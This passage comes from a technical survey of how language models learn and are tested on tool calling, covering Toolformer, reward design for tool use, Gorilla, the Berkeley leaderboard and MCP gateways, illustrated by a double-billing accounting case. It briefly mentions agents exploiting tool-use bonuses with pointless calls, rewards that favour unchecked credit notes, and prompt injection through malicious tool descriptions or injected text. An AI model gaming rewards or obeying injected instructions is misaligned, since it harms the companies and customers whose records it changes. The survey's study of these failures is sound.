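Tools also supply facts that were never in the training data. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model without a search tool could only produce such facts by guessing them token by token.

A model can still memorize how to write the calls, and in *Factored Agents*, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on 30 tools to do this. GPT-4o planned the work and described each call in plain language, and the small model turned the description into a formatted call. In simulated retail customer service, success rose from 37 percent with a prompted GPT-4o to 45 percent with the best small model, but on airline tasks that model lowered success from 29 to 25 percent. The baseline didn't use GPT-4o's own function-calling mode, so the retail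 gain may not hold against a normal setup. Memorized formats also go out of date when a vendor changes its API.

### Why the filter fails for tools that write

Schick and colleagues could run large numbers of candidate calls because none of their tools changes anything. The default settings allow up to 25 calls per text for each tool, or up to 200 for the calculator and translator. If one of the tools were "create credit note", the filter would remove bad calls from the training data only after the accounting system had carried them out.

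Predicting text is also the wrong test for a call that changes a record. If an old email to a customer says "we have credited you 1,240 euros", a call that credits invoice 1042 and returns the amount would make "1,240" easier to predict, but so would a call that only looks up the invoice. The filter would score the harmless lookup about the same as a second, unjustified credit. It would also discard a call that correctly closes the complaint if the system replied only "OK" and that reply didn't help predict the next few words.

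Even tools that only read data cause problems in training when their answers change over time. Today's date doesn't help a model predict the text of a web page from 2017, so Schick and colleagues had the calendar tool return the date in each page's web address. Only about 18 percent of the documents had such a date. Training with tools that look up stock levels or account balances would similarly require a copy of the records from the day each text was written.

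### Learning from finished tasks

Another approach, also used in the ReAct fine-tuning of 2022, is to train a model on successful attempts at whole tasks. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B descriptions of a calculator, a search engine and a translator, but no example calls. The model then attempted trivia questions and school mathematics problems. The researchers trained one version on all the attempts that ended in a correct answer, and another on only those that also used a tool.

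| Llama-3-8B (percent) | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: tool use | Obscure facts: correct | Obscure facts: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 64.2 | 7.2 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| Trained on correct attempts with tools | 48.6 | 75.2 | 35.0 | 84.8 |
| Trained on all correct attempts | 64.6 | 5.1 | 35.7 | 34.7 |

The version trained only on examples of tool use learned to use tools nearly everywhere, and its mathematics got much worse. Toolformer's filter checks whether the result of a call improved the prediction, whereas a correct final answer shows only that the call did not prevent success, and Llama could already answer many of the questions without tools. Training on all the correct attempts worked better because they also included examples without tool use. In the final tests, this version beat the model without tools by 3.7 points on obscure facts and 1.4 on trivia, but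 did slightly worse on mathematics and on a set of real search questions.

Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison, closer to Toolformer's. They trained the model to prefer a correct answer with tools over its own wrong answer to the same question without them. In the final tests, this training did no better than prompting on three of the four sets of questions, and only 0.4 points better on the fourth, which covered obscure facts. They ran one round of self-training on a fairly small dataset, so more data or more rounds might help.

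### Reinforcement learning in simulated systems

Reinforcement learning also uses the results of whole attempts. It can train an agent to change records if the changes happen in a simulation, where a mistake such as a wrong credit note would not harm a customer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a setup with a simulated user, a simulated store of records, and a program that computes the reward.

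The paper uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is common in this line of work. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a score, called its advantage, relative to the rest of its group:

```
A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)
```

R_i is the reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts at the double-billing task succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely.

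The basic method gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If the successful agent searched the invoices three times when once was enough, training reinforces all three searches. *IAPO* (2026) makes this criticism of agents that use tools on images, which can earn full reward despite a wrong or unnecessary call if the final answer is right.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured how rewarding only correct answers affected the number of tool calls. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way to solve mathematics problems with Python, the average number of rounds of tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8. They then continued training but deducted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each call. Across three sets of problems, this cut the average from 5.1 rounds to 1.7 and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, though accuracy on one set of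 competition problems fell from 40.0 to 35.8 percent. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the number of calls by more than half, and accuracy rose slightly.

The same penalty could be dangerous in accounting. In that experiment, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. With the same rewards in billing, checking for payments would reduce the reward by 0.05 but prevent a loss of about 2 whenever the customer had already paid. The check would be worth making only if more than about one customer in 40 had paid. Below that rate, the reward would favour an agent that issues credit notes without checking. A safer reward would penalise a wrong write much more than an extra read.

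Other researchers have changed which calls earn credit. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) reports that rewarding only task completion led to too many calls, while rewarding only precise calls left tasks unfinished, so its reward balances the two. *MATCH* (2026) gives no credit for correct arguments passed to the wrong tool, such as the right invoice number in a call to delete the invoice, and sets a fixed penalty for leaving out a required call. An agent can exploit a bonus for using tools by making pointless calls, so *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) limits how often the agent can earn its bonus in one attempt.

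Partial credit can also help when every attempt fails. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses it to rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding, but adds no partial credit to successful ones. *ToolOPD* (2026) adds guidance from a teacher model, so that training can tell good steps from bad ones within a long attempt.

### Too many calls and too few

Judging whether a tool call was worth making requires knowing how the model would have done without it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. A tool's utility for a question is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. Toolformer uses a similar comparison, but it measures how well the model predicts the next few words instead of the quality of its answer.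 In one test, the models used web search to describe people and things that had come up in real chats.

| Factual accuracy (share of questions with a search) | No search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

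Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a great deal. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing on average. The last column overstates how much better a model could do, because it counts the better of two results, chosen after both are known. Scores vary from run to run, so choosing this way would produce a gain even if the search were useless. Still, bad calls can greatly lower accuracy. Given a calculator for problems with large numbers, a small Llama model used it on 97 percent of them and got 2 percent right. When Wu and colleagues let it use the calculator on only 20 percent of the problems, it got 14 percent right.

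Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in six leading models on school mathematics. Access to tools lowered average accuracy from 93.2 to 86.4 percent on questions the models could usually answer alone, and raised it from 16.4 to 46.0 percent on harder ones. They sorted the questions by the same no-tool scores they used as the baseline, so chance probably exaggerates both changes. Some models also didn't call a tool on problems they almost never solved alone, where one could have helped most.

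Having a tool available can make a model less accurate even when the model doesn't call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models easy questions with and without a related tool that could not answer them. Correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, though it called the tool only 7.8 percent of the time. With a weather tool available, for example, it would not identify an anemometer and replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4 percent. Two models were almost unaffected by the tool.

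Telling a model to call tools less often can also make it skip calls it needs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 test environments with easy, medium and hard tasks for *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on hard tasks too, and each call it skipped there lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as on easy tasks. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it wrote that it would call a tool and then produced no valid call.

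The models' internal activity was a better guide to when a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity, recorded just before the model began to answer, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers used its prediction to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as a statement that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent.

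In the billing case, the agent always needs to check for payments, so the company doesn't need a classifier to decide when it should. The harness can enforce the check by blocking the creation of a credit note until the agent has looked up payments on the same invoice.

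## Gorilla and the Berkeley leaderboard: training and testing on large API collections

Toolformer had five tools, whereas a large company's software offers thousands of operations. Many of these are nearly alike, and vendors rename or replace them after a model has been trained. A developer cannot describe that many APIs in one prompt, so the model must either learn the collection in training or receive the relevant documentation with each request. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried both approaches in *Gorilla* and devised a way to score the resulting calls automatically. The same group later used this scoring method in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where it has outlasted their model.

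### A collection of 1,645 APIs

The collection, APIBench, covers machine-learning models from three public websites, HuggingFace, TensorFlow Hub and Torch Hub. Each "API" is a line of code that loads a model, for instance one that recognises objects in a photograph. Patil and colleagues chose this field because so many of the models do similar things. HuggingFace alone hosted 203,681 models, many of them poorly documented, so the researchers kept only the most downloaded in each category, 925 in all. Another 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub bring the total to 1,645, though the paper sometimes gives different counts for these two smaller sites.

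GPT-4 then wrote ten requests for each API, given the API's documentation, three sample requests and an instruction not to name the API or hint at it. In one of these requests, an engineer at Uber wants to find pedestrians and cars in an image of a street. People wrote only 18 examples.

This task is simpler than most office work. Each request was based on one API's documentation, so the collection always contains an answer and a single call is always enough. The complaint about double billing needs several calls, and if the customer turned out to be mistaken, the agent should not issue a credit note.

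Gorilla is LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on these pairs of requests and calls. The researchers trained one version with only the request as input. For another, they added the correct API's documentation to each request, preceded by a line telling the model to use it for reference. They called this retriever-aware training because a retriever (a search component) would select the documentation when the model was in use. They hoped the model would learn to take calls from the documentation instead of from memory, and so adapt when the documentation changed.

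### Matching a call by its structure

Suppose a request needs an image classifier and the model answers:

```
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

Comparing the generated code with a stored answer character by character would fail on harmless differences, such as an extra space. Running the code would not show whether the model picked the intended API, because many APIs can produce a sensible result. Patil and colleagues point out that more than 40 models can classify an image, and that the DenseNet family alone comes in four configurations.

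They compared the structure of the calls instead. A parser turns the code into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function from its arguments:

```
torch.hub.load
 ├── repo_or_dir = 'pytorch/vision'    must match
 ├── model       = 'densenet121'       must match
 └── pretrained  = True                optional, ignored
```

For each function, the researchers listed the arguments that have to match. The evaluation program looks for an entry in APIBench with the same function and the same values for those arguments. A call is correct if it matches the entry that the request came from. If it matches a different entry, it counts as an error, because the API is real but the wrong one. If it matches no entry, as a call for "densenet999" would, it counts as a hallucination.

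When an agent hallucinates an operation such as "void_duplicate_invoice", the company's system rejects the call and the accounts stay as they were. But an agent that calls "delete_invoice" in error may delete a real invoice, because that operation exists.

The matching ignores optional arguments, so the call above would still pass with "pretrained=False", which loads an untrained network. In an accounting API, an optional argument could determine whether a credit note is posted or stays a draft. The definition of a hallucination also depends on the collection being complete. The HuggingFace collection was far from complete, and a call to a real model outside the 925 would have looked invented. The researchers therefore scored the other models on HuggingFace only on whether they named the right category of task, but matched Gorilla's calls in full, so the HuggingFace scores cannot be used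 to rank Gorilla against the others.

### Results with and without documentation

Torch Hub allows a fairer comparison. Patil and colleagues tested each model with no documentation, with a documentation page chosen by one of two retrievers, and with the correct page. One retriever, BM25, is a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the request. The other, GPT-Index, used an OpenAI model to find the page.

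| Torch Hub (percent of calls) | Correct | Wrong API | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no documentation | 38.70 | 24.70 | 36.55 |
| GPT-4, page from BM25 | 35.48 | 53.22 | 11.29 |
| GPT-4, page from GPT-Index | 59.13 | 39.78 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, correct page | 66.12 | 33.33 | 0.53 |
| Gorilla trained without pages, no documentation | 59.13 | 33.87 | 6.98 |
| Gorilla trained with pages, page from BM25 | 40.32 | 55.37 | 4.30 |
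| Gorilla trained with pages, page from GPT-Index | 61.82 | 38.17 | 0 |
| Gorilla trained with pages, correct page | 67.20 | 32.79 | 0 |

On the Torch Hub test, Gorilla scored 59.13 percent without documentation, about 20 points above GPT-4 and about 11 above GPT-3.5, which scored 48.38 percent. When the GPT-Index retriever supplied a page of documentation, GPT-4 also reached 59.13 percent with no extra training. Gorilla scored 61.82 percent with the same retriever, which put it ahead of GPT-4 by about five requests out of fewer than 200.

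Gorilla also had an advantage in the comparison without documentation. The researchers split the pairs of requests and calls into training and test sets, so Gorilla could have been trained on other requests for the same API. That is a reasonable test for a company whose catalogue stays the same, but it does not show how the model would handle an operation that a vendor added after the model was trained.

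With documentation retrieved by BM25, a keyword search, GPT-4 invented far fewer APIs, but badly chosen pages led it to call the wrong real API more than twice as often, so its overall accuracy fell slightly. An accounting system would therefore reject fewer of its calls but carry out more wrong ones. BM25 might do better in practice, because GPT-4 had written the requests without hints about the API, which left fewer words for the search to match.

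Even when given the correct documentation page, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gorilla all scored between 66 and 68 percent on Torch Hub, and almost none of their remaining failures were hallucinations. Because such different models scored so similarly, the documentation or the reference answers may be partly to blame.

The HuggingFace results are still useful for comparing the two versions of Gorilla with each other.

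| Gorilla on HuggingFace (percent correct) | No page | BM25 | GPT-Index | Correct page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without pages | 71.68 | 11.28 | 28.10 | 45.58 |
| Trained with the correct page | 0 | 17.04 | 47.46 | 91.26 |

The version trained without documentation pages had memorized much of the API collection, and adding a page retrieved by BM25 sharply reduced its performance. According to the paper's table, even the correct page lowered performance, although the text describes that page as making almost no difference.

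Training with documentation pages gave the best result of all, but only when the model was given the correct page at test time. It scored 17.04 percent with a page retrieved by BM25, and with no page it hallucinated nearly every call. The model had seen only correct pages in training, so it had no practice in rejecting wrong ones. RAFT, a later method that the Gorilla project released in March 2024, mixes irrelevant documents into the training data.

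Patil and colleagues also tested requests that included a condition, such as a request for an image classifier with at least 80 percent accuracy on a standard test. Without documentation, Gorilla met the accuracy condition in 47.88 percent of cases, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each met it in 43.66 percent. With the correct documentation page, GPT-3.5 reached 69.01 percent and Gorilla 67.60 percent. Billing has similar conditions, such as whether the customer has already paid.

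### When the documentation changes

The researchers presented adaptation to changed documentation as one of Gorilla's main advantages, but they demonstrated it only with examples, which don't show how often the model adapts correctly. In these examples, the request was to remove the background from a picture. When the researchers edited the documentation to name a larger version of the same network, Gorilla changed its call to match. It did so again when they edited the documentation to point to a different source for the network.

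Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, measured this on a larger scale. They collected 270 real changes to eight popular Python libraries: 128 modified functions, 97 new ones and 45 that the libraries had removed or planned to remove. All came from versions released after December 2023, past the training cutoff of most of the models they tested. Eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of CodeLlama, had to write a short program using each updated function.

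When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, 74.64 percent of the programs tried to use the new version. Of those, only 42.55 percent ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36 percent. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own work added about 11 points, and checking helped more than reasoning. Among programs that did not adopt the change, 16.4 percent of failures came from using the old API, even though the prompt described its replacement.

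These models are old by now, and writing a program from memory of a library is harder than filling in a call whose schema is in the prompt. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested the easier task. They kept the tools' behaviour the same but renamed arguments, left outdated examples in the descriptions, or added tools with overlapping descriptions. On 300 requests drawn from conversations, these changes had the following effects on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

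| Change to the tools | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the descriptions | −1.3 |
| Renamed or reordered arguments | −0.7 |
| One added look-alike tool | −4.7 |
| All of these together | −5.0 |

The look-alike tool caused nearly all of the drop. However, each of these tasks originally offered only one tool, so the model did not have to choose between tools until another was added. The drop could be smaller for a model that already chooses among 50 tools.

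On 200 single calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, with heavier changes and three added tools, Qwen3.5-9B got 45 calls wrong that it had previously got right. All 45 were malformed or incomplete, so ordinary code could detect them by checking them against the schema. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues sent the detected faults back to the model for one more attempt, accuracy rose from 58.0 to 80.5 percent, and no previously correct call became wrong. A second attempt without that information barely helped. However, 11 of the model's 84 wrong calls, a total that includes requests it had failed from the start, fitted the schema, so this kind of check cannot find them.

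The score of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger though now dated model, fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 percent on the same 200 calls, which suggests that better models cope well with renamed fields.

The researchers designed the changes themselves, but compared them with 11 real entries in the change logs of the document service Notion and the payment company Stripe. Six were changes to arguments or documentation like the ones they tested, and three added or merged similar operations. The other two were larger redesigns that fell outside the experiment. In one of the Stripe entries they cite, an operation that creates a preview invoice replaces the methods for upcoming invoices. An agent that knew the old methods would have to learn a new name and a somewhat different way of working.

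### OpenFunctions and the short list

In November 2023 the group released a model called OpenFunctions. Gorilla had to find one API among hundreds, whereas the first version of OpenFunctions received one function's description with the user's request and returned a formatted call with the arguments filled in, according to the Gorilla project's model card. The next version could choose between several functions and make several calls at once. Version 2, released in February 2024, added support for Java, JavaScript and ordinary web requests, and could recognise when none of the functions suited the user's request.

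OpenAI's function calling works the same way, and OpenFunctions was compatible with it. The developer now chooses which functions the model sees, so a person or program, rather than the model, has to narrow a huge catalogue to a short list. Companies have since built catalogues and search systems for this purpose.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard appeared a day after OpenFunctions version 2. In *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, Willison (March 2024) noted that the Berkeley group's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. The rankings deserve some extra scrutiny because the group ranks its own entry, though it publishes the test's code and data for anyone to check.

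### The leaderboard through four versions

The original version of the leaderboard used requests and functions written by experts. In the simplest category, the model fills in the arguments for one function. In others, it chooses from several functions, makes several calls at once, or does both. Most of the scoring uses syntax trees, as in APIBench. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes the matching as allowing reordered arguments and formatting differences but requiring the correct types. An amount written as the text "1240.00" would therefore fail where the function requires a number.

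When a request needs several calls, a model may make the wrong number. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on three datasets. On 200 such requests, one model made the wrong number of calls 36 percent of the time, usually too few, and the other two did so 10 and 5.5 percent of the time. In an accounting system, an agent that made too few calls when crediting three duplicate invoices would leave at least one uncredited.

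Some of the leaderboard's categories ran the calls and checked the results. According to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, these needed at least four keys to outside services, and its sample configuration includes keys for exchange rates, films and map locations. These are lookups, so running them did not test what happens when a model changes a record. Stored answers to live lookups can also go out of date. The Gorilla project's release notes record an update to the expected answers for its executable web requests, along with corrections to other reference answers. The version 4 category list in EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, part of an open-source evaluation library, no longer has separate categories for executed calls.

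The leaderboard also tests abstention, which means making no call when none of the offered tools fits. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports that its three fine-tuned models wrongly called a tool on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 such requests. Every mistake involved a tool whose name or arguments overlapped with the request. For example, one model called a function for searching lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas. Similarly, a customer might ask how the company handles duplicate invoices, and an agent that makes the same mistake would issue a credit note instead of answering.

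Version 2, in August 2024, added "live" data contributed by companies and users. Version 3, in September, added tasks that take several turns of conversation and several calls per turn. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases in that version. The multi-turn cases run in simulated systems, including a messaging service and a car. Some cases lack a function the task needs or a necessary value from the user, and others bury the relevant details in a long context.

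For these tasks, the evaluator does not require one fixed text for each call. It runs the model's calls in the simulation and compares the resulting state, S_t, with the state that the reference calls produce, S*_t, at the end of every turn t:

```
S_t = S*_t   for every turn t
```

This check is closer to what a company cares about. In the double-billing case, an agent could look up the payments before the invoices and still pass, but it would fail if it created the credit note and never posted it.

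Version 4, from July 2025, added web search and memory. The search tasks require several linked steps and recovery from errors, and in one variant the search results come without text extracts. The memory tasks use three kinds of store: labelled entries, a search by similarity of meaning, and a running summary. Version 4 also measures format sensitivity, or how much a model's performance depends on the layout of the prompt and the form in which it must write its calls. EvalScope's category list leaves this measure out, and gives the following weights for the overall score:

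| Part of version 4 | Weight | Main demand on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Search the web in several steps, store and recall information |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Leave a simulated system in the right state after each turn |
| Live | 10% | Write correct calls for contributed requests |
| Non-live | 10% | Write correct calls for expert-written requests |
| Hallucination | 10% | Make no call when no tool fits |

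"Hallucination" here refers to abstention, whereas in the 2023 paper it meant calling an API that did not exist. Under these weights, a model that scored 90 percent on each of the last three parts, 60 percent on multi-turn tasks and 40 percent on agentic ones would get 27 + 18 + 16 = 61 overall. Perfect scores on the last three parts would add only 3 points, so the overall score is a weak measure of how well a model writes single calls.

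### Reading a leaderboard score

In their July 2025 conference paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long tasks remained open challenges. Their lay summary adds that the models still had trouble deciding when not to act. These findings describe models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old.

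A more recent audit of tool-calling tests shows how much marking can affect scores on part of version 4. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 on 50 basic multi-turn tasks, and the official evaluator passed it on 25. Twenty of the 25 failures were mismatches between the final state and the reference. Some were real errors, such as leaving out a required action, but in others the states differed only in punctuation or in a detail unrelated to the request. The evaluator also stopped some tasks at the first mismatch, before the model could correct it.

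Three experts read the full records of 200 tasks from version 4 and disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts. The paper does not break the 40 down into undeserved passes and undeserved failures, so they can't simply be added to the model's score. The audit covered only one model on this test, and its authors were also presenting a competing benchmark. Still, an error rate near 20 percent would make a gap of two or three points between models hard to interpret.

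The strict treatment of corrections is easier to defend in accounting than in general. If an agent posts a credit note for the wrong invoice and reverses it in the next turn, the balance ends up right, but both entries stay in the books. An evaluator that checked only the final balance would miss those entries.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes using a separate parser for each model's tool calls. It reports that, for one family of models, the calling format used in training could not be determined. A parser that expects the wrong format would cause good calls to be scored as failures.

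According to the instructions for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, summary scores count any category the user has not run as zero, and a run on selected cases may give a figure that does not match the official one. The web-search tasks use a live search service, so the same model can receive different results a month later. The evaluation package also had a new release in March 2026. Two scores are therefore hard to compare unless both are reported with the version, categories and calling format.

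### What a correct call leaves unproved

Suppose an agent writes a call to credit invoice 1042 for 1,240 euros, and a syntax-tree match counts it as correct. Whoever wrote the reference answer had already decided that 1042 was the duplicate and that the customer had not paid it. In a real company the agent has to establish both facts, and a payment could arrive between its check and its call.

The match also does not show whether the account has permission to issue credit notes or whether the accounting system accepted the request. If a reply were lost and the call repeated, the second call would match as well as the first.

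Running the task in a simulation answers more of these questions. It can reveal a missing posting or a double credit if the simulated system distinguishes drafts from posted notes. The test will still miss any effect the simulation does not model, such as one caused by a business rule that only one company uses.

Average scores also count all failures equally. An agent that stops to ask an unnecessary question and one that deletes the genuine invoice both get zero for the task, and the simulation then resets. A company would much prefer the unnecessary question, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks.

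A live system can also mislead an agent by returning a wrong value that looks right, such as yesterday's balance. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan introduced faults into tools' replies, and agents reported plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If an out-of-date payment record shows invoice 1042 as unpaid, the agent can write the call that the evidence supports and still credit money that the company should have refunded another way. In April 2024 the Berkeley group released GoEX, an execution engine meant to supplement correct calls by checking actions after they run and undoing them where possible.

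## Connecting agents to systems that already exist: designs and adoption studies

A correct tool call has no effect until other software delivers it to the accounting system. Companies had a version of this problem long before agents, because their programs also needed to exchange data. The simplest solution is to link each pair of systems directly, which takes n(n − 1)/2 links for n systems. MuleSoft, which sells integration software, gives the examples of three systems, which need three links, and five, which need ten. Thirty would need 435. Few companies link every pair, but each link has its own code, and a change to one system can break every link to it.

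An enterprise service bus reduces the number of links between systems by connecting each one to a central program, which routes messages and converts their formats. According to Wang and colleagues, the bus became a bottleneck and was complicated to configure. API gateways, which manage and route requests to many services, require every system to have a standard API, which rules out many legacy systems. Robotic process automation, which uses scripts to imitate an employee's clicks and typing, needs no API but breaks easily.

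With all of these methods, a developer has to decide in advance what will pass between the systems and which fields match. A link can copy each new credit note into the customer system if somebody has programmed it to. An agent can read a complaint that nobody anticipated and work out which operations are needed, but it still needs a connection to each system, and those connections have the older problems in a new form.

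### What MCP standardizes

Before there was a common standard, developers wrote a separate adapter for each combination of agent program and tool. Li and colleagues explain that connecting M programs to N tools this way takes on the order of M × N adapters. With the Model Context Protocol, each program needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N. Connecting five agent programs to 30 company systems therefore takes 35 pieces of software instead of 150.

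In the double-billing case, the protocol would work like this:

1. The host, which is the application that runs the agent, sets up one client for the accounting server and another for the customer system's server.
2. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The accounting server returns a name, description and schema for each of its operations, such as searching invoices, reading payments and creating credit notes.
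3. The host puts these descriptions into the model's input, along with the complaint, and the model chooses a tool and writes a call.
4. The client sends the call to the right server, which passes it to the accounting system and returns the result.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made servers easier to run. Previously, when a client and server shared a session, a company running several copies of the server had to send all of that session's requests to the same copy. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an ordinary load balancer can now spread the requests, and clients can store a tool list for as long as the server permits. Li and colleagues had found that managing sessions took 75 percent of the average response time in a test of one gateway, so the revision should remove much of that delay once clients and servers adopt it.

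Li and colleagues write that the protocol "standardizes interoperability rather than meaning". Two accounting servers could both comply with the standard and offer a tool called "create_credit_note" with identical arguments, but one might save a draft while the other posts the credit immediately. The agent can rely only on the tool's description, which was written by whoever built the server. A malicious description can contain instructions aimed at the model.

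### Finding one tool among thousands

Tool descriptions take up a lot of space in a model's input. Li and colleagues found that descriptions of 120 tools for managing virtual networks took up more than 166,000 tokens with two Qwen models, and more than 56,000 even with a more efficient tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.5 could fit at most 125 of the cloud provider's tools in its input, and Gemini 3 Flash at most 774. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to choose one and fill in the call. As the list grew, the share of requests for which the model made no call rose from 8 to 19 percent.

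Their gateway therefore gives the agent a search tool in place of the full list. It keeps two indexes of the catalogue, one that matches by meaning and one that matches exact words, and combines their rankings:

```
score(tool) = 1/(k + rank by meaning) + 1/(k + rank by words)
```

The constant k stops a single first place from deciding the result. With k = 60, a common choice, a tool ranked second in one list and third in the other scores about 0.032, while a tool ranked first in one and missing from the other scores about 0.016. The model receives the 15 highest-scoring tools and picks one.

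| Search method, 3,616 tools | Right tool among the 15 (percent) | Model then picks it (percent of all requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words only | 67.7 | – |
| Search model trained on a public tool collection | 78.6 | 70.6 |
| Meaning only | 83.1 | 72.1 |
| Both rankings combined | 98.2 | 81.6 |

The combined search almost always finds the right tool, but the agent still chooses wrongly on nearly one request in five. In most of those cases the right tool is already on the short list, so better search wouldn't help. In tests based on production traffic, choosing from 15 suggested tools took an average of 6.2 seconds and 21,000 tokens, compared with 55.7 seconds and 506,000 tokens when the model had all 372 tools in its input.

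A search based on the goal can also miss the tools needed for earlier steps. On the large catalogue, the 15 results included every prerequisite tool for only 24.5 percent of requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1 percent. Li and colleagues reached 100 percent by working out the dependencies from the schemas beforehand. If one operation needs an identifier that another produces, the gateway returns both. For a credit note, this method would find the invoice search, because the credit note needs an invoice number. It would probably miss the payment check, because no field in the credit note depends on it. That check comes from an accounting rule, so someone would have to add it by hand.

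### Wrappers that multiply and go out of date

Someone also has to build the MCP servers. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) cites a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official MCP servers, of which 88.6 percent relied at least partly on an existing web API. About 92 percent of their tools were wrappers that pass a request along and add little. The median server offered only 19 percent of the operations in the API behind it, so an agent might have a tool for creating credit notes but none for posting them. Because each server is a separate program, two teams in one company can wrap the same system twice, with different credentials and access rules.

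DADL replaces these programs with one text file per API, which a single shared program reads and carries out. A simplified entry for the billing case might look like this:

```
tools:
  create_credit_note:
    method: POST
    path: /credit-notes
    access: write
    description: "Create a draft credit note"
hints:
  create_credit_note:
    next_step: "Call post_credit_note. A draft leaves the balance unchanged."
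```

The hint supplies some of the meaning that MCP leaves out. The access label can be "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous", and the shared program checks it against the caller's role before every request. Dunkel points out that the label is only a declaration. If whoever writes the file marks a deletion as "read", the format cannot correct it.

The model is given only two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs a short program calling the operations it found. For a public collection of 1,833 tools from 20 services, this cuts the descriptions in the model's input from about 142,000 tokens to about 1,000, not counting the tokens used by each search and program. The saving depends heavily on the catalogue. Dunkel's tools average about 77 tokens each, whereas the network tools that Li and colleagues tested with the Qwen models took nearly 1,400 each. For a typical single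 service in the collection, with about 92 tools, the reduction is only about sixfold.

This saving also makes the agent's actions harder to see. A clerk whose software normally asks for approval of "create_credit_note" would instead be asked to approve a program, and would have to read the code to find the credit note. Dunkel adds that injected text could get the model to write a program with an unexpected sequence of calls. Each call would still go through the access check, but a sequence of permitted calls can do damage.

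Neither approach keeps a wrapper up to date when the vendor changes the API. AutoMCP, a tool by Mastouri and colleagues, can generate a new server from the API's published specification, but this overwrites any code the company has added, such as a limit on credit amounts. *DeltaMCP* (Pujara, Zhu and Chen, 2026) updates only the tools that a change affects. It compares the old and new specifications and splits the differences by operation. A fine-tuned language model then uses each difference to rewrite the existing code for that tool, and DeltaMCP inserts the new code into the server.

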